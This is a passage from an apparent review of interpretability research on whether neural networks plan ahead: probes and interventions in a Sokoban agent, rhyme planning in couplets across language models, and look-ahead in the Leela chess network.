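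In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. These probes did far better than probes given only the picture of the board. Together, the predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

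The researchers then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" at each square of the short route. They also added a direction pointing into the long route, but only at that route's first square, so the agent had to work out the rest. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent solved the level by the long route, both for these edits and for edits that used random directions of similar size.

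| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits worked up to a third of the time, so a 56% success rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The results at the third layer are close to conclusive.

The agent's behavior is also consistent with an internal plan causing its moves. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for five steps at the start, the plan that the probes decoded became more accurate as the network kept running. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), six such steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. On levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, without it the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.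 The agent also gains time by walking in circles early in a level, and the six forced steps removed about three quarters of this circling.

During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. Probes, interventions and behavior all point to the same long plan. The 2024 study's probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

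The two studies disagreed about one part of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones and measured how often the agent's next action changed as intended. The "best case" column counts an edit as successful if it worked for any of the three alternative directions.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1) | Average success of edits | Best case |
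|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |

The probe for the agent's direction predicted fairly well, but using it to steer the agent had little effect. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, could redirect the agent more than 90% of the time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give a likely explanation in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The numbers that represent the agent's own path affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' handmade levels, the agent had to walk a long way before reaching any box, so its own path mattered. On the standard levels, its plan for the boxes often determines where it goes.

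The 2025 study also intervened on the network without using the probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and the researchers found that 59 of them store planned movements directly. High values in a "right" channel, for example, mark the squares where a box will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the planning channels, which cut the rate by 41.3%.

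Editing the agent-movement channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, while steering along the probe's directions succeeded 20.7% of the time. The probe's directions were partly wrong because they included channels that merely correlated with the plan. So when steering along a probe's direction has little effect, the model may still be using the plan, and the probe may be inaccurate.

The same study traced how the network builds the plan. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sends negative values back along routes that hit an obstacle. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. This is closer to search than the 2024 study's results had suggested, since that study found no sign that the network compares the values of different plans.

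Sokoban is an unusually favorable case for this kind of test because the plan is laid out like the board, so researchers know where to look for each step. With a language model, they don't know in advance which hidden state might hold step 50 of a software project.

### When an intervention succeeds for the wrong reason

An intervention can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state always form a point on or inside a circle of radius 1. If a researcher copies the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1), she gets (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this kind of patching leaves the normal range for almost any shape, given enough patches. They also found that three popular methods produce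 states outside the normal range in real networks.

This is often harmless because the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. But the new state can activate a pathway that is inactive in normal use and happens to produce the answer the researcher expected. She would then conclude that the model relies on a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention changes the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. A natural check is to measure how far the altered state is from normal ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance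 measures did worse than guessing at identifying the misleading interventions, because these tended to produce states closer to normal than the genuine ones did.

A better check keeps each later neuron within the range it shows in normal runs with the same output, and measures how much of the effect remains. It worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but was unreliable when every neuron stayed within range and only their combination was abnormal.

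The risk depends heavily on how the researcher chose the intervention. Some methods train a direction to produce the expected output, which also rewards finding hidden pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, when the planted pathways were easily visible, 81% to 100% of the successes from trained directions came mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The figure reached about 30% on one task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the directions most likely to be genuine. Hidden pathways are therefore a serious concern for trained directions and a smaller one for simple patches. Boosting a feature to five times its usual value is also far from normal use, so the ablation results on "an" are the safer evidence.

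A direction may also affect the output only when a researcher steers the model along it. Hanna and Ameisen added their planning features for nouns such as "accountant" to the opening of children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Steering produced forward planning without the backward planning that the same features support in their original setting.

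The strength of an edit also affects the result. Taufeeque and colleagues found that weak edits failed to move the Sokoban agent and strong ones made it act randomly, so they searched for the best strength for each probe. Reporting only the best setting tends to make the edits look more effective than they are. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the strength on one set of examples and measuring success on another.

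### When an intervention misses a real plan

Suppose two features both represent "accountant", and either is enough to make the model write "an". Zeroing only one has no effect, so an experimenter must zero both to see that the article depends on them. Later layers can also compensate for damage to earlier ones, which Liu and Chen call self-repair.

When researchers stopped editing a bad plan into the Sokoban agent's network, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. They had edited only the current square, so the rest of the board still held the original plan. The location of the edit also matters in language models. In couplets, *What's the plan?* could steer every model by intervening at the last word of the first line, but only some by intervening at the line break, probably because information about the rhyme can bypass the line-break token.

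The tools may also fail to find the features that need changing. In a small test with ten Chinese sentences, Hanna and Ameisen studied measure words, which depend on the noun that follows, like "loaf" in "loaf of bread." The circuits often had no feature for the particular measure word. Yet swapping the planning features for those of another noun changed the measure word as intended up to 52% of the time. The swap worked only about half as often when the researchers held later features fixed. The transcoders must have missed some intermediate step.

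The interventions had little effect for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", which the researchers attribute mainly to having found few planning features. This result could mean either that the model doesn't plan or that the transcoder doesn't capture the plan.

A null result can still put an upper limit on how often an intervention works. If an intervention fails in all 100 independent trials, its true success rate on similar prompts is probably below 3%. This limit applies only to interventions at the same position and strength.

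Researchers can check this by patching more of the prompt. If they replace the hidden states at every layer and position with those from the second prompt, the model must behave as it would on that prompt. They can then patch fewer positions until the effect disappears. In the test on animals in stories, patching only the last token produced the second prompt's animal in under 10% of cases. If patching the last five tokens produced it in 90%, the choice would already be present, spread over several positions. If the effect appeared only when the patch included the description of the scene, the model would more likely be choosing the animal as it wrote.

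## Rhyming couplets: one task on which the methods disagree

Several teams have tested whether models plan ahead when completing a rhyming couplet, and some of them used the same models. Couplets suit a comparison because researchers know where the rhyming word should appear, at the end of the second line, and what it should sound like. Yet one team calls planning for the rhyme universal, while another finds that only one of 14 models uses the rhyme information at the line break. Most of that gap comes from where the teams intervened and what they counted as a plan. A disagreement about whether Qwen3 models prepare for their rhymes is harder to explain this way.

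### A word chosen at the line break

The carrot couplet comes from Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They traced the model's computation back from the final word, "rabbit", and found that an important part of it happened at the line break. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of its line about a starving rabbit. The middle of the line also changed, and it fits the new ending. The researchers then added a "green" feature from another poem at one token after another. It changed the final word only when they added it at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding a "rabbit" or "green" feature made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

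These results are the best evidence for planning from couplets because they concern a particular word that doesn't appear in the first line. After a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", so the effect of adding "green" lasted through a whole line even though the word doesn't rhyme with "light". But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the work, because the model and its transcoder are private. Jacopin (2026) also points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the published results give no steering strengths or baseline probabilities.

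### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the second line, which came an average of eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline based only on token frequency. At the line break of a couplet, it did far better.

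The rhyme also became easier to decode at the line break as models grew. Ma and Rui measured how much more accurate a probe was there than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the difference rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the other two families, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters and clearly positive in the largest model.

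Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run one at a time, sampled 20 completions per pair, and counted how many rhymed with "fear". At the line break, Gemma-3-27B's rate peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The rates for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B stayed near zero at every layer. The table gives the percentage of completions with the new rhyme when they patched all layers at once.

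| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |

Five pairs is a small sample, and the rates for individual pairs in Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90%, but the contrast between models is too large to be due to chance. Ma and Rui also repeated the comparison by steering, with ten rhyme sounds and far more prompts. The new rhyme appeared 85% to 95% of the time when they steered at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, and hardly ever when they did so in the other two models.

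The null result for Gemma-3-12B is especially informative because the model can follow a new rhyme. A patch at the last word worked 90% of the time, but the same patch at the line break never worked. The result for Qwen3-0.6B is much less informative because that model hardly responded to a patch anywhere.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stops working at around layer 30, just as patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30, that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. An attention layer contains many heads, each with its own pattern of which earlier positions it reads. The researchers recorded these heads' output at the line break when only the last word's hidden state had changed, then inserted just that output into an unmodified run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions,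 about nine tenths of the effect of the best single-layer patch. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, so testing heads one at a time would have missed the mechanism.

Jacopin looked for the same thing in smaller models and found a different effect. Adding a feature for "around" at the line break made Gemma-2-2B begin its next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the town, she went about," but the rhyme stayed the same. The feature may have been the wrong kind, because Jacopin chose features by which word they promote as output, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a finished line.

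Jacopin patched Gemma-2-2B's line break at every layer, replacing its hidden states with those from a poem that differed only in the word before the break. The model rhymed with the other poem's word in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could easily produce. The hidden states in each pair of poems did differ, so the line break contained information about the preceding word, but that information had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

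The line break can attend to the word before it and copy the rhyme sound. As Ma and Rui acknowledge, a probe would detect that copy whether or not later positions read it. This accounts for most of the conflict between probes and patches, and it means that both of Ma and Rui's results for Qwen3-32B can be right.

The copy might still be a backup that the model uses only when it cannot attend to the last word. *What's the plan?* tested this in Gemma-3-27B by blocking attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed well with either one blocked, but not with both. The same test on Qwen3-32B would show whether that model can also use the copy at the line break as a backup.

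### Changing the rhyme from the last word

The claim that planning is universal comes from *What's the plan?*, which steered 23 open models at the last word of the first line. The researchers used ten rhyme sounds, with 85 first lines for each, and computed the steering directions as they had for "a" and "an". In nearly every model, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

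The researchers also checked whether the words in the second line prepare for its rhyme. They removed the first line, deleted the last word of the second, and had the model fill it in again. Suppose the second line is "And stood for years, enduring every trick", written to rhyme with "brick". If the words before "trick" prepare for an "-ick" rhyme, the model should supply an "-ick" word more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes. All 23 models did so. They supplied the new rhyme for lines written under steering about as reliably as they supplied the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

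Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion about Qwen3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for that line's rhyme sound and boosted those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since Qwen3-14B normally rhymed about 60% of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the altered line suited the new rhyme better than the original line did. They removed the last word from both lines and let the model complete each one while they kept steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases. They concluded that these models plan forward in couplets but do little backward planning.

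| Source | Model | Method | Position changed | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing and adding word features | Line break | Plans forward and backward |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Patching | Line break | Uses the rhyme information there |
| Ma and Rui | 13 other open models | Patching | Line break | Rely on the last word instead |
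| Jacopin | Gemma-2-2B | Patching | Line break | No plan found |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 open models | Steering | Last word | All plan forward |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 open models | Filling in the last word again | None | All plan backward |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Changing rhyme features | End of first line | Plan forward, with little backward planning |

### Is a sound the model has just read a plan?

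Suppose a model writes a letter that opens "My name is Priya" and, many sentences later, signs it "Priya". If a researcher had replaced the hidden state at the first "Priya" with the one for "Anna", the signature would probably have changed too. The representation at the first mention caused a word far ahead, but the model needn't have planned the signature. It could have retrieved the name from the opening when it reached the signature.

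The last word of a couplet's first line raises the same problem. The hidden state at "fright" represents the sound "-ight" because the model has just read "fright". A model that improvises until its final word and then looks back for a rhyme depends on that hidden state as much as a model that plans does. Changing the hidden state is much like changing the word in the prompt. Four of the five successful patches at the last word that Ma and Rui print changed one of the first three layers, where the hidden state probably represents little besides the word itself.

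Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen3 models do look back in this way. Near the end of the second line, features that mark an approaching line ending activate. They make the model attend to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme sound into the second. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, most of the models produced a rhyme more than two words too soon. When the researchers suppressed the features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time, even on couplets they had rhymed correctly before.

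*What's the plan?* defines forward planning so broadly that the sound at the last word counts, but so would the name at the start of the letter. A definition that covers looking back cannot separate improvising from planning, the distinction the couplet was meant to test. Nainani and colleagues' caution about words already in the prompt should extend to rhyme sounds. This also weakens Hanna and Ameisen's finding of forward planning in couplets, because they too intervened at the end of the first line.

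Apart from the label, *What's the plan?* and Ma and Rui barely disagree. In both studies, changing the hidden state at the last word redirects the rhyme in nearly all models, while changing it at the line break does so in very few. Gemma-3-27B is one of those few in both studies.

Success at the line break is better evidence, because the line break has no rhyme sound of its own. Gemma-2-9B also seems to carry the preceding word's sound to the line break specifically for rhyming. *What's the plan?* identified a feature for "-ight" words that was active at the line break after the first line, where the model needs a rhyme, but not after the second, where it doesn't. If the model carried the sound over regardless, the feature should have been active both times.

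Even so, a model that has carried a sound forward one or two tokens hasn't necessarily chosen a word. To show that it has, researchers need two candidate words that rhyme with each other, since a stored sound would fit both. *What's the plan?* includes a small experiment of this kind, in which the researchers used a first line ending in "tight" and steered at the line break toward either "night" or "light". This changed how often the target word appeared by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B.

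Of these open-model results, the one for Gemma-3-27B comes closest to the "rabbit" finding, but it is based on one test line. The steering direction also came from a few first lines that strongly suggested one of the two words. It may therefore have conveyed a theme, such as darkness or lamps, that made one ending more natural without the model having chosen that ending.

### Two tests of whether a line prepares for its rhyme

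Defenders of universal planning have a good reply to the argument about looking back. A model that ignored the rhyme until its final word could pass the steering test, but its lines shouldn't lead up to the rhyme when the first line is removed. All 23 models wrote lines that still led up to the rhyme without the first line.

That result doesn't show how early the preparation began. Suppose a model writes most of a line freely, looks back for the rhyme three words before the end, and finishes with "in the night". With the first line removed, "She walked along the river in the" is still a fairly good cue for "night". The line would pass even though the model looked only three words ahead.

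Some evidence suggests that models work this way. Hanna and Ameisen found a few couplets in which a feature for "night" was active just before Qwen3-14B wrote "in the night". In Gemma-2-9B, *What's the plan?* found two attention heads that attended to the end of the first line throughout the second. These heads significantly affected the next word only at certain positions, usually toward the end of the line. That would make the planning distance a few tokens rather than a whole line.

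A line could also pass the test because it shares a subject with the first line. First lines that end in "night" or "light" tend to be about darkness, stars or lamps, and so do the lines that follow them. A model asked to complete such a second line may supply "bright" because it fits the subject, even if the line was not written to lead to a rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first line keeps its original subject, but the steering direction may also introduce some of the subject associated with the new rhyme. For some sounds, the researchers limited this effect by spreading the training lines evenly over 17 different words.

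Hanna and Ameisen's test is more demanding. The model still has the first line, and the steering still supplies the new rhyme, so the rest of the line can only add to that information. A weak cue such as "in the" might raise the chance of "night" when the model has no other information, but make no difference when it can look back for the rhyme sound. The two tests therefore measure different things, and a model with short-range preparation could pass one and fail the other.

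The researchers also intervened imprecisely. Qwen3 represents a sound such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the consonant, and the researchers' rule for finding these features missed many of them, so parts of the original sound may have kept shaping the line. Still, the new rhyme appeared only about 40% of the time, so a line that prepared well for it could have raised that rate substantially. The lack of any improvement is evidence against strong preparation.

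Both teams agree that changing the rhyme changes earlier words. In the two larger Qwen3 models, the altered line diverged from the original sooner than random sampling would explain. In Gemma-2-9B, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light." The teams disagree about whether such changes help the model reach its rhyme.

Another of Hanna and Ameisen's results could help settle it. When they stopped steering and gave the model an altered line without its last word, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original line. This might mean the altered lines had begun to favor the new rhyme. But the researchers had kept only couplets the model originally rhymed correctly, so the original lines were almost certain to lead to the same rhyme again.

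A fairer comparison would have the model write a new line for the same couplet without steering, then remove its last word and see how often the original rhyme returns. A rate of 60%, the same as for the altered lines, would mean that steering had not made the lines less likely to lead to that rhyme, while a rate of 90% would mean that it had. Researchers could also cut the lines at several distances from the end to see how early the preparation starts.

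### What rhyming accuracy adds

A model's ordinary rhyming rate is weak evidence about whether it plans. The sound "-ight" has dozens of common rhymes, so a model that looks back for the rhyme sound only at the last moment will usually find a word that makes sense. When the patch is at the last word, Llama-3.1-70B follows a new rhyme three quarters of the time, apparently without using any information at the line break.

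A model's ordinary rhyming rate is more useful for interpreting interventions. Hanna and Ameisen's 40% is two thirds of Qwen3-14B's ordinary rate, so the effect is stronger than it would be if the model normally rhymed every time. A null result isn't meaningful if the model seldom rhymes. Jacopin left Llama-3.2-1B out of the patching test because it rhymed on at most 8% of the lines in the required format.

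Counting rhymes can also mislead when the intervention inserts a word. In Jacopin's steering experiment, the number of lines with the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But many of those lines already contained the inserted word, "around", before their final word. With those lines excluded, the count fell from 20 to 4 instead of rising, so the steering had not redirected the rhyme.

*What's the plan?* found that models that rhyme more often also score higher on all its measures of planning. This would be expected if planning helped models rhyme, but larger models are also better at most things. The measures were less closely correlated when the analysis included only cases where the model rhymed reliably. Starting on the rhyme earlier didn't necessarily produce better rhymes, and some lines reached a rhyming word before their natural end.

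Testing rarer rhymes would make accuracy more informative. Few words rhyme with "grab it", so a model that writes its line without a target may reach a point where neither "rabbit" nor "habit" fits. If success on rare rhymes fell sharply in models that look back late, but not in models that use the line break, that would be behavioral evidence that choosing early helps. It might also partly explain why the carrot couplet shows planning so clearly, while prompts ending in "fear" or "joy" can usually be completed without it.

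### Why Gemma, and what larger models do

Neither size nor tokenization fully explains which models use the line break. Gemma-2-9B uses it, but the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. The position might be easier for Gemma-3-27B to use because its tokenizer gives the line break its own token, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge it with the preceding comma. But Gemma-3-12B tokenizes text the same way and showed no effect. Ma and Rui leave the cause open, and differences in training are the obvious remaining candidate.

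It is also unclear how common word-level planning like Claude 3.5 Haiku's is in stronger models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a newer method that describes hidden states in English. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, it described a plan to end a couplet with "rabbit" before the model wrote the word. Like a probe's result, this doesn't show that the model used the plan. Lindsey and colleagues had published a couplet ending in "rabbit" the year before, so the newer model may have seen it in training.

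Patching requires no transcoder and very little data, so researchers could repeat Ma and Rui's test on much larger open-weight models. Testing pairs such as "night" and "light" would show whether those models have chosen a word at the line break or stored only a sound. Only the developers of closed models can run the test on them.

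## Chess: look-ahead that is computed and then overridden

In four-in-a-row, language models wrote out deeper lines of play than their moves seemed to depend on. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) has the opposite mismatch. In thousands of positions, its network's hidden states contain the winning move and part of the continuation, but the network plays a different move. A test that recorded only its moves would find no sign of lookahead in these positions.

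### A chess engine with its search turned off

Leela combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network's policy head outputs a probability for every legal move, and its value head outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Normally, the search program uses both outputs to explore continuations before choosing a move. To study lookahead inside the network, researchers turn the search program off and play the move to which the policy head gives the highest probability. Any lookahead then has to happen within one forward pass.

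The network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It has one hidden state for each of the board's 64 squares at every layer, much as a language model has one for each token, but its attention layers can move information between squares in any direction. The score of a move depends only on the final hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. If the network represents future moves in the same way, the natural place to look for them is the squares where those moves start and end.

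In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in a version of the chess network Leela that had a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess even without search. They used about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning line. Because an easy puzzle may not require look-ahead, they kept only puzzles that this network solved and a smaller version of Leela did not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the network's own next turn, two plies after the move it is choosing.

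In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, the hidden state at h4 should affect that choice. The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each position, they chose a small change, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the full network's choice but barely affected the smaller network's. They then patched hidden states from the altered position into the original, one square at a time.

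Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching even the most influential of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pairing of squares. Setting the weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing all the other weights had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

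Probes, interventions and behavior therefore agree on these puzzles, as they did for the Sokoban agent. But the researchers excluded every puzzle the network failed to solve, so their results don't show what happens inside the network when it plays the wrong move.

### Longer lines and the opponent's replies

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. The network's look-ahead seemed close to its limit at the seventh move, six plies past the one it was choosing. Patching had a small effect for that move, and a probe did only slightly better than on an untrained network.

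The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move. It worked best when the two preceding moves landed on the same square, as when one player gives up a piece and the other takes it. It responded to this pattern both at the start of a line and two plies later, which suggests a general mechanism. But Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

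To find out whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is consistent with the network comparing the two lines, although some of the puzzle groups were small.

Probes could find the landing squares of the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect. Taken at face value, this would mean that the network represents the opponent's reply without using it. That would be odd, because the third move, which is the network's own, often makes sense only after that reply.

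Jenner and colleagues had found the same lack of effect for the second move and suggested two explanations. The replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much representation. Or hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the network's own move look any worse, in which case the patch would leave the right move's log odds unchanged even if the network used its representation of the reply. A better test would be to patch in a stronger reply for the opponent and check whether the right move becomes less likely.

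The probe results may also overstate how much the network has learned about the opponent's reply, because the probes did noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones even on an untrained network.

### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the puzzles that earlier studies left out. They used the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to the hidden states of an earlier layer to get the output the network would give if the later layers contributed nothing. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training.

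Leela's network rescales its hidden states after every attention and MLP layer, so the standard logit lens doesn't work on it. The researchers kept the rescaling steps and set the contributions of all later layers to zero. They then ran the policy head on all 64 squares to get a probability for each move.

The moves read from the middle layers were weak but not random. In a tournament between layers, playing strength generally rose with depth, and the full network's rating was about 600 points above the next-to-last layer's. Individual moves could rise and fall in the ranking from layer to layer. In one puzzle that the network solved, a winning knight sacrifice was the top move at layer 6. A queen check that simply loses the queen overtook it at layers 9 and 10, but the knight sacrifice finished with a probability of 88%.

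In other puzzles, the right move became the network's top choice at some layer but lost that place in a later layer and never regained it. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 of them using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of its own later winning moves a probability above 50% once the right first move had been played.

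The forgotten puzzles mostly required bold play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, started with a check in 77%, and ended in checkmate in about 46%. In 68% of cases, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

### Was the lookahead still working?

Sandmann's team repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. Patching the landing square of the third move had a clear effect in 86% of the puzzles they could test, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The table compares forgotten and solved puzzles on other measures.

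| Measure | Solved | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Right move on top at the next-to-last layer | 76.7% | 43.7% |
| Median probability of the right move, next-to-last layer | 47% | 26% |
| Median probability of the right move, final layer | 80% | 16% |
| Average win probability before the right move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Average win probability after the right move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

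Probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the drop from 90% to 79% may come partly from these moves being harder to predict from the position, rather than from weaker look-ahead.

Even if the network represents the third move, its middle layers could have produced the right first move without lookahead. Those layers tend to favor checks and captures, which are usually the right moves in these puzzles. With 15 layers each producing a move, at least one could easily be right by chance.

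Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected lookahead and the right move ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the single connection from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting all the other connections in the same head displaced it in 9.8%. When they also cut the matching connection in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

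These figures are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. They show that many of the overridden solutions, though not necessarily most, depended on lookahead. The test doesn't cover the 56% of forgotten puzzles in which the right move had already dropped from first place before the next-to-last layer.

"Overridden" may also overstate what usually happened. The median probability of the right move fell from 26% to 16% between the last two layers. The value head, which uses the same final hidden states as the policy head, put the network's average win probability in these positions at only 21.6%, but this rose to 75.6% when the researchers played the winning move and ran the network again. So the network often computed a promising candidate move and some of its continuation without confidently evaluating the position as won.

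### Steering against safe play

The quiet replacements suggested that the late layers favor safety. To measure this, the researchers used scores from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose authors wrote its evaluation rules by hand. Four of these scores concern safety: the exposure of each king and the threats each side is making. For each layer, they calculated how much its choice of moves would change a score *c* on average:

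Δ*c* = Σ *P*(*m*) [*c*(*s′*) − *c*(*s*)]

Here *P*(*m*) is the probability the layer gives move *m*, and *s* and *s′* are the positions before and after the move. Early and middle layers favored attacking moves. Later layers increasingly favored moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

The researchers then used 10,000 positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the hidden states that most increased each preference. Steering the next-to-last layer against the preference for reducing the opponent's threats worked best. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the direction or its strength.

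On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 that it had previously solved. This raised its overall success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Puzzles reward attacking play, so the gain doesn't mean that the steered network would do better in ordinary games, where an unsound sacrifice usually loses.

In the general set, the same steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Some of the improvement must therefore come from bolder play, whether or not the network had already found the right move. So the 71.7% is not necessarily the share of puzzles in which steering uncovered a finished solution.

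There is better evidence that the final layer suppresses solutions. When the researchers steered at layer 2 instead, the probability of the right move stayed close to normal through the middle layers. About three quarters of the improvement in its log odds appeared only in the final layer, which pushed the move down much less often. Steering along random directions also helped much less than steering along the safety-related ones. A preference for safe play probably explains a large share of the forgotten puzzles, but the researchers have not traced how the network implements it.

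### What the search program recovers

In the 2026 revision of the study, Sandmann and colleagues also turned Leela's search program back on. At each step, the program explores the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the program has reached through that move, *P* is the policy head's probability for it, and *n* is the number of times the program has tried it. *N* is the total number of tries across all moves in the position, and *c* controls how much the program explores. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

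Suppose the policy gives a quiet move a probability of 0.5 and the winning move 0.16. Suppose also that these are the only moves, *c* is 1.7, and *Q* starts at zero for both. After three tries of the quiet move, its score is 0.37 and the winning move's is 0.47, so the program tries the winning move. If the value head then evaluates the new position at 0.7, the winning move's score rises to 0.97, and the program keeps returning to it.

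The table gives the percentage of forgotten puzzles in which the engine played the right first move, for each limit on the number of positions it could search. The second row uses move probabilities from the next-to-last layer instead of the final one.

| Policy used | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.0 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Next-to-last layer | 43.7 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |

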